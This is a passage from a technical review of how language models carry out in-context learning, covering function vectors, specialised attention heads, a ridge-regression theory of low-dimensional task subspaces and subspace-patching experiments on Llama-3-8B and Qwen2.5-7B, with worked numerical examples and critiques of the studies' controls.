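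The contributions are not independent of each other. For each k, Hu and colleagues ran 100 prompts, measured how strongly each of the five answers pointed to the correct k, and correlated these strengths for all ten pairs of examples. Most correlations were negative, so when one example gave a weak signal, others tended to give a stronger one. In the strongest head, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27. If we rescale the five signals to a variance of 1 each, the variance of their total is 5 plus twice the sum of the correlations:

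5 + 2 × (−2.01 + 0.27) = 1.52

The sum would be 5 if the signals were independent, so the total is much steadier than its parts. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction. A position can't read from later ones, so any correction must come from the signals of later examples adjusting to earlier ones. The evidence is correlational, and a direct test would disturb one example and measure the effect on the others. The effect is weaker in the third head, where the sum is about 4, and only one of the three Qwen heads shows it clearly.

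### Which examples count

Word tasks, including English to French, show a similar kind of addition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a function vector v from each single prompt instead of averaging over many. They then blocked the last position's attention to all but one example and the query, which gave a vector for that example alone, and tried to rebuild the full vector from these parts:

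v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In Gemma-2-2B, the real and rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with three, five or ten examples, where 1 means the same direction. The mean R², the share of variation that the sum reproduces, was at least 0.875. Injecting the rebuilt vector produced most of the effect of injecting the real one. In a smaller test with 20 examples, on two tasks and two models, cosine similarities ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

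A head's output is always a weighted sum, but attention weights change from prompt to prompt, and Wang and colleagues used one fixed set of weights w for a whole batch of prompts, so the match was not inevitable. In a control, they replaced the example vectors with ones from other prompts, and the similarity was often still 0.80–0.85 and R² 0.70–0.80. Much of the match thus comes from something that examples of a task share, and a smaller part from the particular words. The shared part is the more promising candidate for a compact carrier of the rule.

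The weights depend on how informative an example is. The pair "menu → menu" fits translation into French, but it also fits copying, while "soldier → soldat" rules copying out. Wang and colleagues put clear pairs in second and fourth place among ambiguous ones. They compared the normal model with a version in which the examples could not attend to each other:

| Weight in the sum | 1st (ambiguous) | 2nd (clear) | 3rd (ambiguous) | 4th (clear) | 5th (ambiguous) |
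|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Normal model | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Clear pairs have more weight than ambiguous ones even in isolation, and the difference grows once the examples can attend to each other. The heads' attention also shifts toward the clear pairs. In prompts about past tenses, "let → let" is ambiguous and "make → made" is clear. The three clear examples out of ten received 32% of the attention in isolation, about an equal share, and 61% in the normal model.

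Contact between examples could improve the function vector by changing which tokens the heads attend to or what they copy from those tokens. In an attention head, the last position produces a query vector (unrelated to the prompt's query), and each earlier token produces a key vector and a value vector. A token receives more attention the better its key matches the query vector, and its value determines what the head copies from it. Wang and colleagues took the query and key vectors from either the normal or the isolated run, combined them with the values from either run, and measured how well the resulting function vector worked in all four combinations.

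Suppose accuracy is 40% when the queries, keys and values are all isolated, 60% when only the queries and keys are normal, 45% when only the values are normal, and 70% when all three are normal. Making the queries and keys normal adds 20 points if the values are isolated and 25 if they are normal, an average of 22.5. Making the values normal adds 5 points if the queries and keys are isolated and 10 if they are normal, an average of 7.5. These averages are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain between contributors, and they add up to the full gain of 30 points.

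Across six models and 180 settings with ambiguous examples, information passed between examples contributed at least five points through queries and keys in 146 settings and through values in 56. Values reached five points without queries and keys also doing so in only three settings. Passing information between examples therefore helps mainly by directing attention to the informative ones. It often made little difference on ordinary, unambiguous tasks, where neither route reached five points in 48 of 90 settings.

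The last position's query vector gets most of this preference from the examples. When Wang and colleagues replaced that vector with one from a prompt with examples of an unrelated task, attention moved from clear pairs to ambiguous ones. Changing only the word to be answered mostly reduced attention to the examples as a whole, except in capitalisation tasks. In exploratory tests, query vectors from prompts that just repeated each word often worked almost as well as those from prompts with the correct pairs. The heads can apparently find the examples that reveal the rule without already having a precise version of it.

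Wang and colleagues' account fits well with self-correction. The heads roughly add up the examples' contributions, but each contribution already depends on the examples before it.

### Recognising the options and choosing an answer

Classification tasks allow a further division of the work. To label a review, a model must recognise that the possible answers are *positive* and *negative*, and then choose between them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these steps task recognition and task learning, and looked for heads that specialise in each. They used the unembedding vectors of the labels, the directions in the residual stream that raise each label's score. If a is a head's output and P projects onto the subspace built from these directions, then:

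recognition score = length of Pa

learning score = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by the recognition score

Suppose the correct label, *positive*, has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and *negative* has (0, 1, 0). A head with the output (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of about 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with the output (1, 0, 5) scores 1 on both measures, because only a small part of its output lies along the label vectors, but that part favours *positive*.

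In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The first result partly follows from how the heads were chosen, since the recognition score selects the heads that write most strongly towards the labels. Tests with altered prompts are more independent of this selection. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts so that there was no mapping left to learn, removing learning heads had little effect, but removing recognition heads still severely impaired performance.

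Recognition heads attend to the labels in the examples and overlap with induction heads. Removing induction heads also hurt accuracy badly, mainly because the model stopped answering with valid labels. Yin and Steinhardt had found only a small effect in larger models, but they had left the top FV heads in place. Copying is also more useful in classification, where the right answer usually appears in the prompt, than in translation.

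For the French prompt, recognition would mean favouring French words and learning would mean choosing *chien*. Yang and colleagues' scores are hard to apply to that case because two labels define a small subspace, while the unembedding vectors of thousands of French words could span most of the residual stream. The heads' effects also depend on the type of task. In classification, adding the recognition heads' outputs to prompts without examples restored accuracy, and the learning heads' outputs had weaker effects. The learning heads' outputs worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review.

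Learning heads attend mostly to the query, and a head that does so may carry facts about the query instead of the rule. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* gives an example in Gemma-2-27B. To complete "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with *Ottawa*, the model must work out that Oshawa is in Canada. The researchers patched the output of two heads in layer 24 from a prompt that paired universities with telephone codes into one that paired cities with capitals. The capital of the country from the university prompt, which had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands, became the model's first choice in more than 40% of cases and was among its top ten in at least 73%. These heads carry the country, while deeper heads distinguish capitals from telephone codes. A patch at the last position can therefore change the answer without transferring any part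 of the rule.

### Adding a rule or removing the alternatives

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that examples mainly remove information from the query's representation, whereas in the accounts so far the heads add information it lacks. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer *President* when the user wanted *Male*. On this account, the state at the last position contains information for many possible tasks, and the examples filter out everything except the information for the intended task.

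They first built such a filter artificially. In Llama-3.2-1B, they compressed the last position's 2,048 numbers to a few numbers, then expanded these back to 2,048. They trained only this filter, using queries without examples, paired with the correct answers. On the sentiment of film reviews, the model's accuracy without examples was 4.5%. A bottleneck of two numbers improved it substantially, and one filter reached 88%. When they retrained only the second half of that filter to answer "A" or "B" instead of *positive* or *negative*, accuracy was 84%, but retraining only the first half gave 0%. The first half seems to extract the sentiment, and the second half to determine which words express it.

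But the filter doesn't isolate the effect of removal, because its first half includes a constant term that adds a fixed vector to every state, much as a function vector does. The filter was also trained on the correct answers, so it might have learned to classify reviews instead of capturing what the model does without the filter.

Cho and colleagues therefore looked for the same process in ordinary prompts. As they added examples, the states for different queries came to vary along fewer directions in the middle and later layers, and more of the remaining variation passed through the trained filter. They then identified "denoising heads", whose removal reduces that share, and measured accuracy without them on six classification datasets:

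| Model | Correct label among the examples? | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 73.4% | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |

Denoising heads are rarely induction heads, and they matter most when the correct label is missing from the examples, so the model can't copy it. The correct answer to the French prompt is also missing from its examples. However, even intact models do poorly when the label is missing, so these heads account for much of a weak ability.

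On capitals, no filter of any size did better than the unfiltered model, although Todd and colleagues' function vector for capitals was among their most effective. Cho and colleagues argue that classification discards information because many reviews share one label, while each country has its own capital, so the model must keep track of the country. They did see signs of removal in English-to-Chinese translation. Without examples, the state seems to contain information for several target languages, and examples suppress the unwanted ones. But they could not train a linear filter to reproduce this suppression. For the French prompt, removal might explain why the model settles on French, but not how it translates *dog* as *chien*.

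Both accounts describe addition, because a head can only add to the residual stream and removes something by adding its opposite. They differ in whether the head adds the same vector for every query. Suppose the states for two queries are (4, 5) and (2, −5), and the first coordinate is the relevant one. Adding the fixed vector (6, 0) gives (10, 5) and (8, −5), so the difference between the states is unchanged. Removing the second coordinate gives (4, 0) and (2, 0), which requires adding (0, −5) to the first state and (0, 5) to the second.

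Each method therefore largely misses the other's effect. Function vectors are averaged over queries, which hides any removal that depends on the query. Cho and colleagues measure variation between queries, which doesn't change when every state shifts by the same amount. Both effects could occur in the same model, which is consistent with the studies of single heads. The addition heads and the recognition heads read mainly from the answers in the examples, while learning heads and denoising heads read mainly from the query. These studies used different tasks and selected heads by different scores, so it is unclear how far their categories overlap.

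Instructions may cause a shift without removal. In Llama-3.2-1B, an instruction to predict a review's sentiment raised accuracy from 4.5% to 22%, and one that also named the two labels raised it to 49%, but Cho and colleagues' measures of removal hardly changed in either case. Cho and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples work by different mechanisms, which agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that the two rely mostly on different heads.

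## Statistical theory: when an inferred task has few dimensions

Six numbers per head were enough to tell thirty addition rules apart. Statistics gives a reason to expect such small codes, because if the possible rules differ in only a few ways, one has to infer only those few differences from the examples. Tang and colleagues develop this idea for linear regression, where one can calculate exactly what a set of examples reveals, and use it to predict what patching a language model should show.

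In their model, an input x is a list of d numbers instead of a word, and the output y is a weighted sum of them:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The weights w are the rule. Every example in a prompt follows the same w, and the learner has to estimate it well enough to answer the query. In general that means estimating d separate numbers. Tang and colleagues assume, however, that every rule in the family has the form

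w = Uβ

The r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that stay the same across tasks. Only the r numbers in β change, and r is much smaller than d. The output is y = β · z, where z = Uᵀx lists the r coordinates of the input x along the columns of U. The rest of x varies from input to input but does not affect y.

Tang and colleagues call the span of these directions the concept subspace. It is a subspace of the inputs, but they later use the same name for a different object, a subspace of activations.

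### Ridge regression as a stand-in

To calculate what the examples reveal, one has to assume some method of learning from them. Tang and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

average of (y − w · x)² over the examples + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term pulls the weights towards zero, which keeps the estimate stable when examples are few or nearly redundant. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares. The solution is

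ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹ × (average of yx)

where S is the average of xxᵀ, a matrix that records how the input coordinates vary together in the examples.

There is some evidence that transformers behave like this. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that carry out ridge regression on the examples in a prompt to any desired precision. This proves that the architecture can implement ridge regression, but not that training produces it. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) describes earlier experiments with trained models. Moderately sized models resembled ridge regression when the prompt had no more examples than weights to estimate, and large models with longer prompts came close to least squares.

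Studies disagree about whether the resemblance holds on data unlike the training data. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), trained transformers behaved much like gradient descent, another method for solving the same problem, even on kinds of input absent from their training. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent when the outputs came from an unfamiliar distribution. Ridge regression is thus a reasonable approximation of how trained transformers behave on familiar problems. The transformers in these experiments were also trained on regression problems, whereas language models are trained on text.

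### How irrelevant inputs leak into a prediction

Ridge regression as defined above doesn't know U, so it estimates all d weights. Tang and colleagues show that its prediction nevertheless splits exactly into two parts:

prediction = z · β̂ + leakage

The first part is what ridge regression would predict if it were given the directions that matter and only had to estimate β. The leakage contains all the effects of not being given those directions.

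Suppose each input has two coordinates and only the first affects the output, with w = (2, 0), so β = 2. The prompt contains the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with output 2, and λ = 0.1. Then S is the identity matrix and the average of yx is (2, 0). Dividing by 1 + λ = 1.1 gives ŵ = (1.82, 0). The penalty shrinks the first weight from 2 to 1.82 and leaves the second at its true value of zero.

Now replace the second input with (1, 0), whose output is also 2. The average of yx becomes (2, 1), and the weights have to satisfy

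1.1ŵ₁ + 0.5ŵ₂ = 2

0.5ŵ₁ + 0.6ŵ₂ = 1

The solution is about (1.71, 0.24), so the irrelevant coordinate now affects predictions:

| Inputs in the prompt | Estimated weights | Prediction for (1, 3) | Prediction for (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1.82, 0) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (1.71, 0.24) | 2.44 | 0.98 |

The correct answer is 2 in every case. The leak has two causes. Because of the penalty, regression on the first coordinate alone gives β̂ = 1.82 and leaves 0.18 of the true weight unexplained. In the second prompt, the two coordinates also happen to vary together (their product averages 0.5), so the second can partly stand in for the first. The leaked weight is

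0.5 × 0.18 / 0.37 = 0.24

where 0.37 is the part of the second coordinate's own entry in S + λI that the first can't account for. In the first prompt, the product of the coordinates averages to zero, so nothing leaks. Nothing would leak in either prompt if λ were zero, because these outputs contain no noise and least squares would recover (2, 0) exactly.

### Which errors depend on the number of dimensions

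Tang and colleagues' main theorem bounds both parts of the error for M examples. It assumes that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the inputs are uncorrelated in the long run, that λ shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and that M is at least some constant multiple of r. Let V be the total variance of the irrelevant coordinates. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the following hold with high probability:

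error in estimating β ≤ √r / M

change in the prediction per unit of change in the irrelevant input ≤ √(Vr / M)

The first bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, d, so the rule is as easy to learn from 4,096-dimensional inputs as from 100-dimensional ones. But the second bound can still depend on d through V, so a low-dimensional rule is not enough to make ridge regression insensitive to irrelevant inputs. If each irrelevant coordinate has a variance of 1, then V = d − r. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and M = 100, the second bound is about 10, and it takes 9,900 examples to bring it down to 1. If the irrelevant coordinates had a total variance of only 1, the bound would be about 0.3 with the same 100 examples.

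The guarantee also weakens if the assumptions hold only approximately. When relevant and irrelevant coordinates are correlated in the long run, not just by chance in one prompt, the second bound gains a term that more examples don't reduce. Noise in the outputs gives the estimate of β an additional error proportional to √(r / M), which falls more slowly than the original 1/M term as M grows. The noise also adds to the leakage by an amount that r alone doesn't control.

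The same result has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a learner knows U, starts with a standard normal prior for each number in β, and sees outputs with noise of variance σ². Its best estimate of β is exactly the ridge estimate in r dimensions with λ = σ²/M. In the example above, λ = 0.1 and M = 2 correspond to σ² = 0.2, and after either prompt the learner's posterior for β has mean 1.82 and variance 0.09. Because the learner knows U, it ignores the second coordinate and predicts 1.82 for every query in the table, so leakage results from not knowing U.

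A full Bayesian belief about the rule takes more numbers to describe than the rule itself. The belief's mean takes r numbers, which are enough for the best single prediction, but its uncertainty takes up to r(r + 1)/2 more.

### Learning which directions matter

A learner can't find the subspace from one task, however many examples it has, because those examples reveal only w, a single direction. To recover all r directions, it needs at least r tasks whose β vectors are linearly independent, and it must know which examples come from the same task. If it averages yx over examples from all tasks, the result is zero, because rules with opposite weights are equally likely and cancel out.

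Data from enough tasks can determine the subspace, but not the axes within it. For example, the rule w = (3, 4, 0) lies in the plane of the first two coordinates in three-dimensional space. With the usual axes, its coordinates in that plane are β = (3, 4). With the axes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), they are β = (5, 0), but w and every prediction stay the same. Hu and colleagues used this freedom when they recombined the six directions of an addition head into waves. In language tasks, the first axis of an estimated subspace therefore need not stand for "French" or anything else in particular.

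A model could learn these directions during training, when it meets many tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove that this happens in the best possible version of a very simple model, a single attention layer without the usual softmax function. Its training tasks have weights drawn from a subspace. As the number of examples grows, its prediction approaches

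ŷ = x · Pw

where P is the projector onto the span of the training tasks. Training thus supplies the subspace, and the prompt supplies the position of the current rule within it. This suggests a middle position on the question that Brown and colleagues left open, whether models learn tasks from a prompt or recognise them.

The projector also determines which new tasks the model can learn. Suppose all training rules lie along (1, 0), and a test rule lies along (0.6, 0.8). The model keeps the 0.6 and loses the 0.8, so its expected squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 for a rule of average size, however many examples it gets. In general, if the training rules fill one r-dimensional subspace and the test subspace is tilted from it by an angle θ in every direction, the error is

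r sin²θ + σ²

If training includes some rules along (1, 0) and others along (0, 1), the projector keeps both coordinates. The model can then learn the rule along (0.6, 0.8), even though training included no mixtures. For two five-dimensional subspaces and noiseless outputs, Kwon and colleagues guarantee that prompts of 100 examples keep the expected squared error below 0.5, compared with 5 for always guessing zero. The guarantee doesn't depend on d, because the projector already removes the irrelevant directions. A small GPT-2 model they trained on 20-dimensional inputs showed the same pattern in both cases.

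A follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows that diverse training doesn't help with rules outside the span of all the training subspaces. It also shows that the simple model first learns the directions that different task groups share, because they receive a stronger training signal, and then quickly learns the rest.

When training data are limited, error on a test task inside the span also depends on how strongly the training tasks favoured its direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a similar attention model when training and test tasks favour different directions. More varied training tasks lower the error on well-matched test tasks but can raise it on tasks along directions that were weak in training. The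 paper's measure of mismatch also predicted the performance of ordinary nonlinear transformers on regression.

Language tasks need not combine the way these linear rules do. If they did, a model that had learned "take the last item" and "translate into French" could always do both together, and adding the two tasks' vectors should work. Todd and colleagues found that adding function vectors worked only for some tasks and models.

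### Two candidate rules

Bayesian inference can reduce a prompt to a few numbers even when the rules are not linear. In the simplest case, a prompt follows one of two known rules. Suppose the first has a prior probability of 10%, and each example is three times as likely under the first rule as under the second. The odds start at 1 to 9 and triple with every example. If the examples are independent given the rule, taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition:

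log odds = log prior odds + sum of the examples' log likelihood ratios

Here the log odds start at −2.2 and rise by 1.1 per example, so the probability of the first rule rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Two prompts with the same log odds should lead to the same answer to a query, whatever examples they contain. A learner therefore needs to keep only one number, or K − 1 numbers for K candidate rules.

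Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this to relate examples to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They tested five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions each. The examples were questions answered as the persona would answer them, and "yes" was the matching answer for only half of the questions. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for matching and non-matching answers. For N examples and steering strength m, they propose

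log odds of the persona = b + kN^(1−α) + am

The constant b is the model's prior inclination. The middle term is the evidence, and its exponent is below 1 because each additional example adds less. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior.

The formula predicts how many examples are needed before the persona is more likely than not. With the made-up values b = −4, k = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 1, the log odds reach zero when √N = 4 − m. This requires 16 examples without steering, 9 with m = 1, and 25 with m = −1.

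Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B's average behaviour with up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The results for similar-sized Qwen and Gemma models were nearly as good. In a task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96. The formula fails for very strong steering, which pushes answers towards chance even after many examples. In one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

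These results are good evidence that the effects of examples and moderate steering add up on the log-odds scale, but weaker evidence that the model stores a one-dimensional belief, because with only two possible answers a single number describes the output whatever the internal state. A changed prior and a fixed amount of extra evidence are also indistinguishable in the formula, since both would add the same constant.

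Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the internal state in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from processes that switch between hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state, which for three states means two free numbers. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the residual stream, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and model. Replacing the part of the activation inside the probe's subspace with one for an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, while replacing it with a suitable one left them nearly as good as before. The models thus seem to use a compact belief, though they formed it from thousands of letters instead of a few examples.

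A language model's belief about a single number can lie along a curve, as the circle's radius did in the small models trained from scratch. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from normal distributions with means from 300 to 700. The model's states traced a curve as the mean changed. When they moved a state in a straight line from the average state for a mean of 300 towards the average state for 700, the model's predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Moving the state along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the intended distribution.

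### From regression to a transformer

The regression model assumes that outputs are weighted sums of the inputs, that inputs follow a normal distribution, and that the rules lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Few-shot language tasks may not meet these assumptions. Translation fits them poorly, since turning *dog* into *chien* takes knowledge of individual words, which a few weights can't supply. Because the theory assumes low-dimensional rules, it can show what follows if language tasks have few dimensions, but not whether they do.

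Tang and colleagues treat the step from regression to transformers as a hypothesis. They suppose that at some layer the model's state has the form

h = Tβ̂ + the rest

where T is a fixed matrix that writes the estimated rule into the residual stream, and the rest has little direct effect on the output once β̂ is fixed. If so, patching a few task-aligned directions should restore much of the lost accuracy, patching the complement or unrelated subspaces of equal size should not, and inserting the component from another task should make the model follow that task. The hypothesis doesn't fix the size of the subspace. The theorem needs at least r examples, while the patching tests used prompts of 12 examples and found a subspace of about 70 dimensions, but nothing in the theory equates that number with r.

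The theorem describes how outputs depend on inputs, and different internal computations can produce the same outputs. Kwon and colleagues' attention layer is an example. One can write its prediction as the query multiplied by an estimate of the rule, but the layer never has to form that estimate. It can compare the query with each example's input and average the outputs, weighted by the match:

ŷ = average of (xᵢ · Px) yᵢ over the examples

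Suppose the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the output 2, and the projector keeps only the first coordinate. The query (1, 3) then matches each example with a weight of 1, and the average of the weighted outputs is 2. The layer writes this answer at the query's position but doesn't write the rule there. A patch at this position would transfer the answer for that one query and would be useless for another.

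Successful patches also would not distinguish the regression account from one in which the model chooses among K rules it already knows. Such a model needs only K − 1 log odds to represent its choice, so it too could have a compact, task-aligned subspace that passes all three tests.

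## Subspace patching on factual relations and word meanings

Tang and colleagues tested the predictions of their regression theory on Llama-3-8B, using prompts about facts. All the examples in a prompt follow one relation, such as country → capital. For this relation, a prompt might contain "Japan → Tokyo" and "Kenya → Nairobi" and end with "France →". As in the translation prompt, the examples don't contain the answer.

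The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods for changing single facts inside a model. It has 21,919 records across 34 relations but only 749 distinct answers, so many subjects share an answer. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts with 12 examples and used 90 queries per relation that were not among the prompt's examples. They corrupted prompts by breaking the link between subjects and answers, for instance by shuffling the answers.

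### Estimating the concept subspace

To choose a layer, the researchers patched the whole state at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. Patching had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14 and began to help in layers 15 to 20, and recovery rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30, near the end of the model's 32 layers, because a linear method can find the relation only once the model represents it explicitly.

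The estimate starts from two matrices. Each row of H is the last-position state for one clean prompt. The matching row of Y is the unembedding vector for the first token of the correct answer, which is the direction that raises this token's score. For n prompts, the cross-covariance is

C = HᵀY / n

An entry of C is large if one coordinate of the state tends to rise and fall with one coordinate of the answer vector. Singular value decomposition then factors C into UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, ordered by how strongly they vary together with the answers, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure that strength. The concept subspace is the span of the first r columns, where r is the smallest number for which

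(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (sum of all the σ²) ≥ 0.98

Suppose there are four prompts, with three numbers in each state and two in each answer vector:

| State | Answer vector |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 9) | (1, 0) |
| (−4, 0, 9) | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1, −9) | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1, −9) | (0, −1) |

The third coordinate of the state varies most, but its products with the answers cancel out, so it gets no weight. The first coordinate has a singular value of 2 and the second has 0.5. Their squares are 4 and 0.25, so the first coordinate accounts for 94% of the total. That is below the 98% cutoff, so both are kept. Principal component analysis, which doesn't use the answers, would have picked the third coordinate first.

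In Llama-3-8B, this procedure selected 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The number stayed between 68 and 74 for prompts with 2 to 12 examples, and it fell from 69 to about 61 as the estimation set grew. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher counts to noise in small samples. They don't claim to have found an exact dimension, since the number depends on the estimator and the cutoff. They describe the method as equivalent to fitting a linear probe and taking the main directions of its weights, but in general that is true only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

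### How much the subspace restores

The main test compares patching the subspace, its complement and the whole state. Tang and colleagues repeated this test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the same cutoff gave a 45-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional state at layer 27 of 28.

| Condition | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Recovery rate | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.0% | | 32.5% | |
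| Proper examples | 66.0% | | 57.0% | |
| Whole-state patch | 65.5% | 98.1% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Concept-subspace patch | 60.5% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 83.7% |
| Complement patch | 40.0% | 0% | 21.0% | −46.9% |

In Llama, copying 73 dimensions restored most of the lost accuracy, and copying the other 4,023 restored none of it. In Qwen, copying the dimensions outside the subspace made the model perform worse than no patch, perhaps because it combined parts of two states that don't normally occur together.

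The recovery rates are probably less precise than their decimal places imply. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that the tests used 200 queries instead of all 3,060. If so, the whole-state and subspace patches in Llama differ by ten correct answers, and one more correct answer would raise the recovery rate by about two percentage points. Tang and colleagues also say they used 90 held-out queries per relation for both estimation and testing, so it is unclear whether they tested the subspace on queries they had not used to fit it.

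The baseline is more seriously ambiguous. They call it "corrupted" in their formula for the recovery rate but "zero-shot" where they report the 40.0%. A patch has much more to restore in a prompt with no examples than in one with shuffled answers.

Another of their experiments shows why this matters. They ran the model with n examples and with none, took the difference between the two states, and split it into a part inside the subspace and a part in the complement. They then added each part to the run without examples:

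| | 1 example | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55% | 75% |
| No examples + subspace part | 51% | about 66% |
| No examples + complement part | 39% | 58% |

The subspace part already reached about 66% with four examples, but the complement part also became much more useful as the number of examples grew. If the main baseline was a run without examples, these two tests use the same operation, because a complement patch also adds the complement part of the difference between two runs. Yet with 12 examples, accuracy after patching the complement was 40.0% in one test and 58% in the other.

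The results are easier to reconcile if the main baseline had shuffled examples. The complement might then carry information such as the layout and the type of answer, which a shuffled prompt already supplies but a bare query doesn't. This fits Todd and colleagues' baselines, in which GPT-J did far better with shuffled examples than with none, although their tasks were different. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy with 12 proper examples also differed between the two tests (66.0% and 75%).

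Tang and colleagues accept that the complement is informative, and call the subspace the dominant carrier of the relation, not the only one. This seems right, because the second experiment shows that some useful information lies outside the 73 dimensions. The 0% recovery shows only that the complement could not restore performance from that particular baseline.

### Replacing one relation with another

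To test control, Tang and colleagues used subjects that occur in two relations, such as France, which has both a capital and an official language. They ran the model on examples of one relation and replaced all or part of its layer-30 state with that from a prompt about the same subject but the other relation. In Llama, swapping the whole state overrode the original relation in 76.0% of cases in one direction and 64.0% in the other, almost exactly what the model scored when given examples of the inserted relation. In Qwen, swapping only the concept subspace worked in 59% and 56% of cases, compared with 69% and 61% for the whole state and 8% and 5% for the complement.

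They then compared the Llama subspace with others of the same dimension:

| Subspace swapped | Override success |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Concept subspace | 58.8% |
| Random subspace | 2.3% |
| Subspace from an unrelated task | 3.3% |

The random subspace is a weak control. On average, 73 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain only 1.8% of the squared length of any given change, so this patch barely alters the state. The subspace from an unrelated task is a stronger control because its directions come from real activations, and patching it also failed. An even stronger control would use the 73 directions along which the states for these same relations vary most. That would show how much of the effect depends on fitting the subspace to the answers.

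The swaps also don't establish what the subspace carries. The inserted state comes from the same subject and from very late in the network, so it may already encode the answer *French* as well as the relation "official language". Matched-rank controls also don't rule out the failure that Makelov and colleagues describe, in which a patch works through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

When Tang and colleagues repeated the swaps at every layer, whole-state swaps began to work in the middle layers, before subspace swaps did. In later layers, subspace swaps worked nearly as well. They conclude that the model first represents the relation in a more spread-out form and then compresses it into a few directions. But their estimator finds directions that vary linearly with the answer's unembedding vector, so it could miss a compact representation that the model has not yet turned into an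 answer.

### Noise, layout and the number of examples

Adding noise is the closest these experiments come to a test of necessity. Tang and colleagues took queries that the model answered correctly and added random noise in the subspace, its complement or the full space, matching the total size of the noise across the three conditions. Small amounts had little effect in any condition. When the noise was about twice as long as the state, accuracy fell to the low twenties in percent with noise in the subspace, but stayed at roughly two-thirds in the other two conditions. The model is clearly more sensitive to noise in the subspace, but confining the noise to 73 directions also makes it about seven times stronger along each of them than spreading it over the complement, and the experiment did not include another 73-dimensional subspace for comparison.

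If the subspace represents the relation, it should be similar whether the examples use arrows, questions and answers, or full sentences. Tang and colleagues combined five relations with these three layouts and measured how the examples changed the last-position state. They then computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when members of a group lie close together and far from other groups.

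| Space | Grouped by relation | Grouped by layout |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Concept subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| Complement | 0.022 | 0.173 |

The subspace separates relations but hardly distinguishes layouts, while the complement does the opposite. This supports the suggestion that the complement helps a bare query by supplying layout information. In a related test that changed only the layout and not the examples, the average cosine similarity between states was 0.98 in the subspace, 0.89 in the full space and 0.79 in the complement.

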